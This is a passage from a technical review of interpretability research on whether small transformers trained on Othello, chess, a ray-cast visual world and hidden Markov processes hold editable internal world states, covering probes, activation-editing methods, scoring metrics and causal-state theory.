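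Edits to the board also failed to steer the predictions of a one-layer model, although it played legal moves about 95% of the time. A probe read its board about as well as in the first layer of the large model, where accuracy was 90.8%. A model with four layers and a single attention head responded much as the eight-layer model did. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the large model completes the board in its middle layers and uses it there, so later edits come too late. They averaged over only 50 games, and they compared the results with the model's own output after the other move instead of with the rules. That choice of reference probably makes little difference to the comparison between layers, because the large model is nearly always right about legal moves.

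The most recent edits to the original model change several squares at once. Lee and colleagues gave each square s a vector r_s and each colour c a vector f_c, and trained a probe that scores the pair as

r_sᵀ B f_c,

where the matrix B is a linear function of the activations. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as separate linear probes for all the squares, because it uses the same three colour vectors everywhere on the board. To flip a disc, they replaced one colour vector with another in B and translated the change back into activations. On 1,000 test cases the errors were close to zero even with several edits together, and adding ordinary probe directions worked about as well.

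The result is less impressive than it looks, because the experiment tested ten strengths for each edited square, in every combination, separately for each test case. This shows that some strength nearly always works, but not that a researcher could have picked the right one without already knowing the legal moves.

Other architectures also learn the game. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on it, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time after training on the full set of random games, but 33.8% to 77.2% of the time, depending on the model, after only 2,000 games. Pretraining on ordinary language often made the models worse at Othello. A linear map could bring one model's activations close to another's, which suggests that they learn similar representations.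 Yuan and Søgaard made no edits, so they did not test whether the other models use those representations in the same way.

### Two sets of rules in one model

Language models learn from text that follows many different conventions, and the same opening words can lead to quite different continuations. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, built a small version of this problem. They trained transformers on pairs of Othello-like games, so that one list of moves could produce two different boards. Each game has a starting position, a rule for which moves are legal and a rule for updating the board. Besides the standard game, which they call Classic, they used three variants:

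- NoMidFlip flips only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line. If White traps four black discs, the middle two stay black. The boards agree until someone traps at least three discs in a row.
- DelFlank starts with the discs spread out, allows any move next to one of the player's own discs, and removes trapped discs from the board.
- Iago has exactly the same rules as Classic but scrambles the tokens, so that each one stands for a different square.

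Each model had the same size as Othello-GPT and trained either on 20 million games of one kind or on 20 million of each of two kinds. (Brodjian and colleagues simplify the rules instead, keeping the model and the analysis fixed.)

The correct prediction is still exact when a list of moves fits both games. Under random play, the probability of a list in one game is the product of 1/N over all its turns, where N is the number of legal moves at that turn. Suppose Classic and NoMidFlip offered equally many moves at every turn except one, when Classic offered 8 and NoMidFlip 10. The likelihoods then have the ratio 1/8 to 1/10, so the list comes from Classic with probability 5/9 and from NoMidFlip with probability 4/9. If Classic now allows 6 moves and NoMidFlip 8, a move that is legal in both games should get

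5/9 × 1/6 + 4/9 × 1/8 ≈ 0.148.

A move that is legal only in Classic should get about 0.093, and one that is legal only in NoMidFlip about 0.056.

Chawla and colleagues score the model's probabilities Q against these correct ones, P, with

1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U),

where U gives every token the same probability and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. A perfect prediction scores 1 and blind guessing scores 0. All the models scored between 0.983 and 0.997, including those trained on two games. Unlike a count of missed and extra moves, this score would penalise a model that put 90% of its probability on one legal move.

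**Shared board representation.** Chawla and colleagues tested whether the mixed models keep a separate board for each game. They trained probes on each game and compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was about 0.95 for Classic and NoMidFlip and about 0.67 for Classic and DelFlank. They then edited boards in one game using the other game's probe directions. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the matching probe, even for Classic and DelFlank.

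The obvious explanation is that the model stores both games' boards in a shared form. However, the researchers added the directions at all eight layers with a strength they had not fully tuned, and they acknowledge that this may push the activations too far. A strong push in roughly the right direction could hide smaller differences between the two representations.

**Scrambled names.** The probe directions for Classic and Iago had a similarity of only 0.03, no better than chance. The best possible rotation raised the similarity to 0.98. That high figure is only suggestive, because a rotation of a 512-dimensional space has a lot of freedom to fit 192 directions, and it brought even shuffled probes to 0.68.

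A test on whole activations gives better evidence. Chawla and colleagues estimated one rotation from matching pairs of Classic and Iago games, using all layers together. They then ran the model on new Classic games, rotated the activations at a single layer, and checked the predictions against the correct moves in Iago's vocabulary. Rotating at any of the first seven layers gave nearly perfect scores, compared with −2.9 without the rotation. At the eighth layer, the rotation worked for the first prediction but got worse as the game went on, since no later layers remained to process the rotated activations. This tests much more than flipping one disc does, because the edit translates the entire state and the rules determine the correct result.

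**Openings that fit both games.** Some openings are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but leave different discs on the board, so the model has to estimate how likely each game is. In layers 1 to 4, a probe for this probability did no better than one given only the raw moves. From layer 5 onwards, its accuracy was about 90%. Adding a direction that represents NoMidFlip changed the predicted moves a lot at layer 5 and little at any other layer.

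Chawla and colleagues traced the decision to the feedforward block in layer 4, one attention head in layer 5, and the feedforward block that follows it. The layer-4 block produces a strong signal for squares on which the two games disagree and almost none elsewhere. To test this path, they steered it on new openings and measured the probability the model gave to moves that are legal in only one of the two games. Before steering, moves legal only in Classic had 48% of this probability. Steering towards Classic raised their share to 68%, and steering towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. A complete switch would have produced 100% and 0%, so the edit towards NoMidFlip was almost complete, while the edit towards Classic made less than half of the possible change. The same procedure with the next most important head in layer 5 had no effect.

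The path matters only in a minority of positions. Disabling it lowered the total probability on legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but raised the probability on moves that are legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. An experiment on ordinary positions could easily have missed what the path does.

Classic and DelFlank diverge much faster. Out of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 still to fit Classic at move 5 and about 19 at move 10. A longer move list that fits both games almost certainly comes from Classic, and the model hardly tracks the alternative. On such lists, probes at layer 5 read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with 67%. Steering at layer 5 had no effect, but steering at layers 2 and 3 moved the predictions towards DelFlank. The layer-2 edit also raised the layer-5 probe's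 accuracy on the DelFlank board from 67.1% to 77.4%.

The best layer for an edit differed between two models with the same architecture and similar tasks. Someone who found that layer 5 was best in the NoMidFlip model and then tried only that layer in the DelFlank model would have wrongly concluded that no edit could steer the choice of game. Chawla and colleagues trained each model only once and always mixed two games in equal parts, so it is unclear how the best layer varies between training runs or with unequal mixtures.

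### What the correct moves leave open

Researchers can use the rules of Othello to check whether an edited model predicts the right moves, but not to determine how it arrives at them. One network could replay the whole game, flipping the discs one move at a time, while another could estimate the colours from thousands of local clues. If both end up with a correct board and use it to choose legal moves, both will pass the same editing test.

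Othello-GPT seems to rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that are each right most of the time. It probably does not replay the game step by step. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take about 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game, and the model has eight.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule, which earlier researchers had found in a single second-layer neuron (one of the numbers inside a feedforward block). If someone has just played a4, and b4 and c4 both have discs, the neuron marks b4, c4 and d4 as "theirs". This is often correct, because a disc on a4 tends to trap b4 and c4 against d4. It can be wrong when a4 was legal because of a different line, since b4 and c4 may then keep their colours. This shortcut is not part of the rules of Othello, and it covers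 only a small part of the board.

Singh and colleagues then looked for rules of this kind automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move, to predict how active the neuron would be. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons or fixed them at their average values.

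Singh and colleagues also tested individual rules. A move can be legal because of a certain diagonal or row, so they switched off the neurons for one pattern and compared positions with that pattern to positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. Over the 48 squares outside the central sixteen, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases with the chosen pattern and in 0.76% of the others. The tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons do roughly what their trees describe. But the move kept more than 1% of its probability in over 90% of cases with the chosen pattern, so other parts of the model must also detect that it is legal. They also mention separate circuits that pass changes of ownership from one turn to the next and do not follow simple rules.

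The model may be able to find the legal moves without the full board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which a probe first classifies all 64 squares correctly with the layer at which the top predictions first match the legal moves. From about move 30, the predictions sometimes matched at an earlier layer than the probe, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Few empty squares remain by then, and a larger proportion of them are legal, so a simpler calculation may be enough. Edits to the board in 1,000 late-game positions still worked, with an average of 0.112 errors. The late layers evidently respond to a changed board even when the model often has the legal moves before the board is complete. The low error count did not reveal this second route, which they found only by comparing layers.

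The standard scores are also a poor guide to how often the model makes an illegal move over a whole game. Cao and colleagues had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games by sampling from its probabilities, and 115 of them contained an illegal move. That is roughly one illegal move in 500, about twenty times the error rate that Li and colleagues measured for the single most probable move. Sampling sometimes picks one of the many illegal squares to which the model gives a very small probability, and a test of only the top-ranked moves doesn't count these errors.

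Cao and colleagues tested whether the activations reveal illegal moves. They distinguished three violations: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any discs, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent. They replaced one move in each of a set of real games with an illegal one, so the two versions differed in a single token. A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, and another classified them as legal or as one of the three violations with 78% accuracy.

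They also built a detector that needs no labelled violations. It measures how far the layer-5 activations move from one turn to the next, and looks for a point after which these steps are shorter than usual for that stage of a legal game. Given one illegal and one legal move at random, the detector scored the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This rose to about 75% when they measured the steps in the features of the best sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions. At the threshold they chose, the original detector caught 66% of illegal moves but also flagged 32% of legal ones, too many for it to be much use on its own.

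Their evidence is a correlation, and they leave it to later work to test whether pushing the activations in some direction would make the model break a particular rule. The results of such an experiment would be harder to check than those of the edits to single discs. Researchers could use the rules to confirm that the resulting move was illegal and to identify which rule it broke, but the rules do not give probabilities for illegal moves or determine what the board should look like after one.

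## Why a state that can be read may resist editing

Most experiments on Othello models use the same rules, so they cannot show whether edits succeed because of how transformers work or something particular to Othello. Brodjian and colleagues tested this by changing only the environment. They trained separate copies of one transformer design, with eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream, on four versions of Othello and several versions of a simple visual world. For each copy, they checked whether editing the activations produced the output that a simulator gives after the corresponding change. Probes could read the state of the environment in every model, but edits worked in only some.

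### Four rule sets and a world of discs

In standard Othello a move has to trap enemy discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Brodjian and colleagues changed these two rules separately and together:

- Adjacent-flip allows a move next to any of the player's own discs, including diagonally. Trapped discs still flip, but only 0.27 of them per move on average, compared with 2.2 in the standard game.
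- Adjacent-noflip has the same placement rule, and no disc ever changes colour.
- Standard-noflip still requires a move to trap enemy discs, but leaves their colour alone.

The training games again consist of random legal moves, and an edit switches the colour of one disc after 20 moves.

In Rayworld, the visual environment, two discs drift at constant velocity across a flat area for 40 frames without touching each other or the walls. An observer looks in from one end along a fan of 128 rays. Each ray returns 0.8 if it meets the bright disc first, 0.4 if it meets the dim one first, and 0 if it meets neither. The model reads these 128 numbers for each frame and learns to predict the next frame. The simulator's state consists of each disc's position and velocity in two dimensions, eight numbers in all. The model never receives a disc's distance, but a more distant disc covers fewer rays. An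 edit moves one disc to a random free spot without changing either disc's velocity. Other versions use fewer rays or make discs vanish for up to 12 frames at a time.

Every model closed at least 99% of the gap between a predictor that ignores the history and the best possible predictor, so poor training cannot explain a failed edit.

### Three editors

Let z be the activations at one layer for the latest move or frame, and s* the state that the researcher wants to set.

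- Pseudoinverse injection uses a linear probe Wz + b and makes the smallest change to z that moves the probe's reading to s*: z ← z + αW⁺(s* − Wz − b). W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, and with α = 1 the probe reads exactly s*.
- Gradient steering uses a probe with one hidden layer and takes 100 small steps that reduce L, the error of its reading relative to s*: z ← z − η ∂L/∂z. It does this again at every later layer, much like the original Othello edits.
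- The inverse map is a small network g that predicts the activations from the state. Its output replaces the activations completely: z ← g(s*).

Pseudoinverse injection and gradient steering can move the activations only in directions that a probe supplies, so they may fail because the probe found the wrong directions. The inverse map needs no probe, and it can show that a model responds to a state written into it even when steering fails. All three editors learn from ordinary runs, not from examples of the outputs that their edits should produce.

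### Scoring an edit in two ways

The Edit Index considers only the part of the output that the edit should change, meaning the squares whose legality changes or the rays whose values change. On that part, let d_new be the root-mean-square difference between the edited model's prediction and the correct output for the edited state, and d_old the difference from the correct output for the original state. Then

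Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new).

It is +1 if the prediction matches the edited state and −1 if it still matches the original one. The Edit Fidelity covers the whole output:

Edit Fidelity = 1 − (error after the edit) / (error without the edit),

where both errors are root-mean-square differences from the correct output for the edited state. Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if its index is at least +0.4 and its fidelity at least 0.25.

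The edit from the previous section that turned d4 white shows how this works. It changed the correct probabilities from 1/3 each for c3, c5 and e3 to 1/5 each for c5, d2, d6, e3 and f4. Suppose the edited model gives 25% each to c5 and e3, 15% each to d2, d6 and f4, and 5% to c3. Legality changes at c3, d2, d6 and f4. On all four squares the prediction is 0.05 away from the new correct value, so d_new = 0.05. It is 0.283 away from the old value at c3 and 0.15 away at the other three, so

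d_old = √((0.283² + 3 × 0.15²) / 4) ≈ 0.192

and the Edit Index is (0.192 − 0.05) / (0.192 + 0.05) ≈ +0.59. Over the whole board, the error is about 24% of what a perfect but unedited model would have, which gives a fidelity of 0.76. This edit passes on both scores.

Fidelity matters because an edit can make the intended change while damaging the rest of the prediction. In one test on adjacent-noflip, the inverse map reached an index of +0.65 but a fidelity of only 0.08.

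### Readable states that do not respond

The table gives the Edit Index for each editor at its best layer and strength, with fidelity in brackets. The two probe columns show the skill of a linear probe, where 1 means perfect readings and 0 means readings no better than a constant guess. One probe reads the model's activations, and the other reads the list of moves or frames directly.

| Environment | Probe on inputs | Probe on model | Pseudoinverse injection | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
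|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 (0.70) | +0.83 (0.72) | +0.81 (0.62) |
| Adjacent-flip | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 (0.17) | −0.06 (0.21) | +0.66 (0.49) |
| Adjacent-noflip | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 (0.19) | −0.96 (−0.01) | −0.03 (0.26) |
| Standard-noflip | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 (0.00) | −0.97 (−0.01) | −0.93 (−0.01) |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.305 | 0.872 | −0.10 (0.04) | −0.16 (0.04) | +0.59 (0.66) |
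| Rayworld, 5 rays | 0.277 | 0.850 | +0.14 (0.15) | −0.10 (0.14) | +0.81 (0.77) |
| Rayworld, 5 rays, positions in 14 bins | 0.522 | 0.926 | +0.51 (0.30) | +0.60 (0.54) | +0.91 (0.75) |

Every editing method succeeds on standard Othello, but none succeeds on the two versions without flipping, even though probes read the boards of those versions best. A probe given only the list of moves reads these boards just as well, so the success of a probe on the activations is weak evidence about what the model computed.

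In Rayworld, the inverse map succeeds in every version, while both probe-based editors fail on continuous positions. With α = 1, pseudoinverse injection makes the linear probe output exactly the new position, yet the predicted frame hardly changes. Both editors do better when the probe predicts a category instead of a coordinate. The 14 bins in the last row group positions by which rays a disc covers. On a model with 8 rays, bins of this kind raised gradient steering to +0.59, while evenly spaced bins placed without regard to the rays raised it to between +0.35 and +0.39. The model's activations seem to follow what the observer sees more closely than where the discs are.

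Brodjian and colleagues chose the best layer and strength on the same 1,000 cases they report results for, but they used one setting for all of them. When they chose the settings on separate cases, no score changed by more than 0.1.

The inverse map in the table, which failed on adjacent-noflip, had to work at every stage of the game. A version fitted only to positions after 20 moves succeeded, with an index of +0.86. It also worked after 18 moves but failed after 19, when the other player was to move. Describing the discs as black and white instead of "mine" and "theirs" did not help. The general map worked when it switched one disc of each colour at once, provided a real game could reach the resulting board. The model therefore responds to changes of colour, but the researchers found no single map from board to activations that worked throughout the game.

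### Which layers accept an edit

In the standard Othello model, the inverse map g works only after layers 4 and 5, with indices of +0.57 and +0.81. At every other layer, editing with it makes the prediction as a whole less accurate than no edit. Even when Brodjian and colleagues wrote in the activations that g predicts for the unchanged board, the output stayed accurate only at these two layers.

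They also blocked later layers from attending to earlier moves. Blocking from layer 7 onwards raised the model's prediction loss by only 0.013 nats, from layer 6 onwards by 0.076, and from layer 5 or earlier by more than 0.258. The model probably assembles the board from the move list in its first five layers and then works out the legal moves from it. If researchers write in a new board too early, later layers are still collecting information from the real moves. If they write it in too late, they erase calculations the model has already made from the old board. This would also explain why Hazineh and colleagues could read the board in the last two layers but not edit it there. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) describes the same pattern in a language model that makes recommendations. The model's belief can still be read in its upper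 layers, but editing it there no longer steers the recommendation.

Rayworld has no such stage. Pseudoinverse injection fails at every layer, while the inverse map improves from −0.23 at the input to +0.59 after layer 6. To find out why, the researchers passed the activations from each layer straight to the output layer. A rough picture of the next frame appeared after layer 3, and most of the final picture after layer 5. They suggest that the model shifts its recent frames along and refines the result, without ever computing the discs' two-dimensional positions. If so, the inverse map would succeed by writing in an approximation of the half-finished picture.

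Two further tests support this explanation. Replacing the last three frames of the history with frames from the edited world worked about as well as the inverse map (+0.63), but replacing only the last frame failed (−0.09). g predicted only about a third of the variation in the activations at the layers where its edits worked best, so much of that variation seems to have little effect on the next frame. Patching in the activations from a complete run on the edited world scored +0.91, well above the inverse map, so more effective edits are possible.

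A successful inverse map shows that researchers can control the output by choosing a state, but not that the model contains that state.

### What a predictor has to remember

Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, offers a reason why a model might not contain the simulator's state. Take two histories x and x′, such as two lists of Othello moves. They are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow:

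x ~ x′ if and only if P(future | x) = P(future | x′).

Each group of equivalent histories is a causal state. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in *Computational Mechanics* (1999) that causal states are the smallest summary of the past that still allows optimal prediction. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) explains that the current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state, so updating the summary doesn't require the earlier history.

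The simulator's state can contain more than this, as it does in standard-noflip. If we number the columns 1 to 8 and add each square's column and row numbers, White's starting discs, on d4 and e5, have even totals, and Black's, on d5 and e4, have odd ones. Moving one square along a row or column switches the total between even and odd, while the totals on any diagonal are all even or all odd. As long as each colour stays on its own kind of square, every disc on a diagonal has the same colour, so neither player can trap a disc diagonally. Along a row or column, a player can trap only one disc at a time, so the new disc lands two squares from the player's old one. Both squares have even totals or both have odd ones, so the pattern continues for the rest of the game.

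The colour of every disc thus follows from its square. A predictor needs to track only which squares are full and who moves next, so two histories that match on both belong to the same causal state. A probe can recover the colours perfectly, even from an untrained network, but the model's predictions would not improve if it stored colour separately, in a form that an edit could change. The training games also provide no evidence of what should happen if a disc on d4 were black, whereas the simulator can still compute an answer because its rules apply to any board. An editing method may therefore fail this test even if nothing is wrong with the method.

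In standard Othello, by contrast, discs flip often and their colours affect which moves are legal, so the causal state is much closer to the full board. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that complicated rules leave fewer ways to summarise the board more simply and still predict equally well. This remains a hypothesis, and adjacent-noflip does not fit it neatly. In that game, legal moves depend on colour, so an optimal predictor has to distinguish boards that differ in one disc.

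Causal states determine what information a predictor needs but not where a transformer stores it, which probably complicates editing. If discs are never flipped, each one keeps the colour of the player who placed it. A transformer can look up that move whenever the colour is needed, so gathering all the colours in one place would help it little. In support of this, the inverse map's index rose from −0.03 to +0.40 when the researchers wrote the single-disc edit both at the latest move and at the move that had placed the disc.

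### Making the state more editable

The theory also suggests how to make a model keep more of the simulator's state. Let u be an input that the model does not predict, such as the direction from which it will next view a scene. Two histories are now equivalent only if

P(future | x, u) = P(future | x′, u) for every possible u.

Each additional input adds a condition. It can split a causal state into smaller ones but can never merge two.

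Brodjian and colleagues therefore drew each Rayworld frame from a different viewpoint and gave the model the next viewpoint only after it had processed the current frame. The step that predicted the next frame could read only the activations from processing the current one, so these had to contain enough information to draw the scene from any viewpoint. With 8 rays, the index for continuous positions rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for pseudoinverse injection and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient steering, so both editors now passed. With 128 rays, the index rose less, to +0.20 and +0.14 respectively, and both editors still failed.

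When the predicting step could read the whole history instead, the indices fell to −0.79 and −0.61. The model could then delay looking up what it needed until it received the viewpoint. Showing it five fixed viewpoints in every frame didn't help either, although probes read the positions almost perfectly in that version.

These results agree with the theory, but the successful model differs from the ordinary Rayworld model in two ways. It is not given the next viewpoint, and it cannot access the history. The second restriction alone might make edits more effective, because the prediction then depends entirely on the edited activations. A model with the second restriction and one fixed viewpoint would help separate the two explanations.

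Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, reached a similar conclusion for an idealised learner. They describe the world with d hidden variables, each equal to +1 or −1, and measure a function's complexity by its degree, the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term, so x₁x₂x₃ + x₁ has degree 3. Their learner always selects the solution with the lowest total degree. For a single task, computing the hidden variables first never gives a lower total than answering directly from the input. With many tasks, the learner can reuse the hidden variables, which gives a lower total if the reductions in degree across all the tasks add up to more than d². Drawing a scene from many viewpoints is much like having many tasks, although real training favours low-degree functions only approximately.

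### Processes with a known optimal state

In Othello and Rayworld, researchers have to argue about how much information an optimal predictor would keep, but for a small hidden Markov process they can calculate it. Such a process has a few hidden states, and at each step it emits a symbol and either changes state or stays in the same one, with fixed probabilities. An observer who sees only the symbols usually can't be sure of the state. The best they can do is keep a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state, and update it with Bayes' rule after every symbol.

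Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and the symbols A, B and C. These are the probabilities of emitting A while moving from one state to another:

| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| State 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
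| State 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

If η is the current belief, written as a row of three numbers, and T is this table, the belief after seeing A is

η′ = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT).

Suppose the observer starts with no information, so η = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and then sees A. Adding up each column of the table for A and dividing by three gives ηT = (0.85, 0.075, 0.075)/3. These entries add up to the probability of seeing A, which is 1/3. Dividing them by 1/3 gives the new belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The next symbol is then A with probability 0.674, and B or C with probability 0.163 each. If B comes next, the same calculation with the table for B changes the belief to about (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

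Each belief is a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The beliefs that Mess3 sequences produce form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on such sequences and fitted a linear map from its 64-number residual stream to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations formed the same fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences before fitting, the map sent all the activations to the centre of the triangle, so the fit had not forced the activations into the expected shape.

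With a different process, the model kept more information than it needed to predict the next symbol. This process has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. The model still represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its internal beliefs matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than the distances between next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31). This pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers, so an edit at one layer could miss part of the state.

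In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to the transformer's mechanism by adjusting the equations for optimal prediction to fit what attention can compute. They used the adjusted equations to predict the attention pattern and the geometry of the activations for a family of these processes.

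### Editing a belief

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the beliefs they found. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tested this on the same trained network by comparing its output after each edit with the exact probabilities for the new belief.

An ordinary least-squares probe read the beliefs with a mean squared error of 0.00009, but edits along its directions had almost no effect and left an error of 0.214 in the output. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ for large weights, gave a probe whose reading error was about 40 times larger, but its edits left an output error of 0.002, about the same as edits with DAS. The researchers used the results of edits to choose λ, but not to fit the probe.

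They explain this with a formula for the weight that a probe gives to each principal direction of the activations:

w = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples. Suppose the activations hardly vary along some direction, with a variance of 10⁻⁸ and a covariance of 10⁻⁶. Least squares gives it a weight of 100. With λ/n = 10⁻⁵, the weight falls to about 0.1. A direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.2 in both cases. In the actual network, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Testing the probe on new sequences did not reveal the problem, since it still read the beliefs more accurately than the ridge probe. Emneby and colleagues found the same contrast between the probes' edits when they edited people's birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B.

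The same fault may have contributed to the failures in Rayworld, where Brodjian and colleagues also fitted their linear position probes by least squares. But it is unlikely to explain them fully. The team also tried edits based on the reverse regression, which measures how the activations change on average when a position changes, and the best of these had an index of only −0.02.

On hidden Markov processes, the reverse regression can work very well. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, trained transformers on two processes that respond to each other's symbols. They approximated the activations as

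h ≈ c + E₁b₁ + E₂b₂,

where b₁ and b₂ are the beliefs about the two processes, and changed one belief by adding E₁(b₁′ − b₁). In their main experiment, this closed about 98% of the gap between the unedited output and the exact answer. Moving a belief only part of the way moved the output by the corresponding amount. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) also reports that steering a belief shifts the model's predictions by as much as Bayes' rule requires.

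Not every edit worked, however. When one of the two processes came from a different simple family, Ehrlich and colleagues closed between 69% and 90% of the gap in three cases, but in the fourth the edit left the output further from the right answer than before. They could measure this failure precisely from the exact probabilities, but they do not know what caused it.

The effect of an edit also depends on the process. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) kept the hidden dynamics of a four-state process the same and varied how much each symbol revealed about the state. Linear probes were about as accurate at recovering the beliefs from untrained networks as from trained ones. The edits replaced the activations with an average for one hidden state, and were scored by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct output for that state. With informative symbols, the right average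 reduced the divergence from 0.785 to 0.323, while the wrong one raised it to 0.938. With uninformative symbols, the right average reduced it from 0.039 to 0.022, but the wrong one reduced it almost as much. In that version, all four states emit the symbols with similar probabilities, so even a perfect edit would change the output very little.

### How close this comes to an analytic solution

Hidden Markov processes come closest to the weather modellers' exact flows, because researchers can calculate the correct probability of every symbol after any change of belief. In Mess3, for example, changing the belief from (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) to (0.075, 0.85, 0.075) should swap the probabilities of A and B. An edit with no effect has a graded error of 0.51, and researchers can measure an error of 0.01 just as easily.

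Researchers can also measure the model's error before any edit. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compares the uncertainty in a transformer's predictions with the exact value for a hidden Markov process. The average difference was 0.000075 bits for sequences of up to 20 steps, the length used in training, and 0.0125 bits for sequences of 30 steps. An edit on longer sequences would therefore start from a less accurate model, and researchers could allow for this when they judge the result.

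A shallow-water code stores the depth of the fluid at known grid points, so modellers can compare it directly with the formula. A transformer's internal state is harder to check this way, because Bayes' rule determines the belief an optimal predictor needs but not how the transformer has to encode it. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the 36-belief process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. A linear edit could fail in such a network even though the network's predictions are exactly right.

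Shai and colleagues also used tiny processes, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. A realistic board game has too many possible positions for the residual stream to give each one its own dimension, so a model has to compress its belief about the position. Othello models do this with a few directions for each square, but researchers found those directions by experiment, and the theory does not yet predict what form the compression should take.

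## Chess models: an exact board and an inexact player

Most of the Othello models learned from random moves. Human chess games are closer to language because people choose the moves, and websites such as Lichess publish millions of these games with the players' ratings. The rules determine the board after any list of moves and which replies are legal, so an edit to the board has a reference response, much as in Othello. But a person's choice among the legal moves also depends on skill, so the rules do not give the exact probability of each move.

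The board is harder to track too. A square can be in 13 states instead of three, each type of piece moves differently, and some rules depend on earlier moves. A king may not castle if it has already moved, for instance, so two boards that look the same can allow different moves.

### Asking for the board in chess notation

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, proposed using chess to measure whether a language model tracks the state of the world a text describes. They wrote each move as a starting square and an ending square, which let them test the model's tracking of the board through prompts, without a probe. After the moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, they could add f1 and see which ending square the model predicted. A white bishop stands on f1, so the legal ending squares are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. A prediction of g2 would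 suggest that the model had failed to track the white pawn there.

After training on 200,000 games, the model's top answer was legal 97.7% of the time, compared with 74.0% after 15,000 games. It did worse when the prompt named a piece other than the one the player moved next, with 91.9% of answers legal. When a piece had R legal squares, only 85.6% of the model's top R answers were among them. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this to the training data, because people play sensible moves and ignore many legal ones. A second experiment supports this explanation. They put the letter of the moving piece before 15% of the training moves, so that an N could be used to prompt the model for a knight's current square. This model gave a correct square at least 99.6% of the time.

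Counting missed legal moves, as researchers do for Othello, would penalise a model of human chess for leaving out moves that hardly anyone plays. The main chess experiments therefore check only whether the moves an edited model predicts are legal.

### Taking a piece off the board

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained an 8-layer and a 16-layer model on 16 million Lichess games. The models read the games as plain text, one character at a time, and had no other information about chess. The 8-layer model played legal moves 99.6% of the time, and the 16-layer model 99.8%. Linear probes with "mine" and "yours" labels classified 99.1% and 99.6% of squares correctly, respectively, against about 75% for untrained networks.

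To test whether the models use this board, Karvonen let a model choose a move, say a pawn from c2 to c3. He then removed that pawn from the activations by subtracting the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2", without changing the list of moves. He sampled five new moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without the pawn. Over 5,000 positions, 92.0% of the edited 16-layer model's moves were legal on the new board. Without the edit, the figure was 40.5%, because the model usually moved the missing piece. For the smaller model, the edit raised the figure from 41.0% to 90.4%.

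Karvonen's figures show that the edit did more than stop the model from moving the pawn on c2. That alone could have scored well, because nearly all the remaining moves would be legal with or without the pawn. But only 85.4% of the edited 16-layer model's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% of its moves must have been legal only on the new one. A queen moving to the vacated c2 would be an example. A model that had merely stopped using the pawn would almost never play such a move.

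In the c2 pawn example, however, the edit also made the probe's readout of the other pawns less distinct. Choosing the best edit strength for each position, instead of using one strength for all of them, raised the success rate to about 98%.

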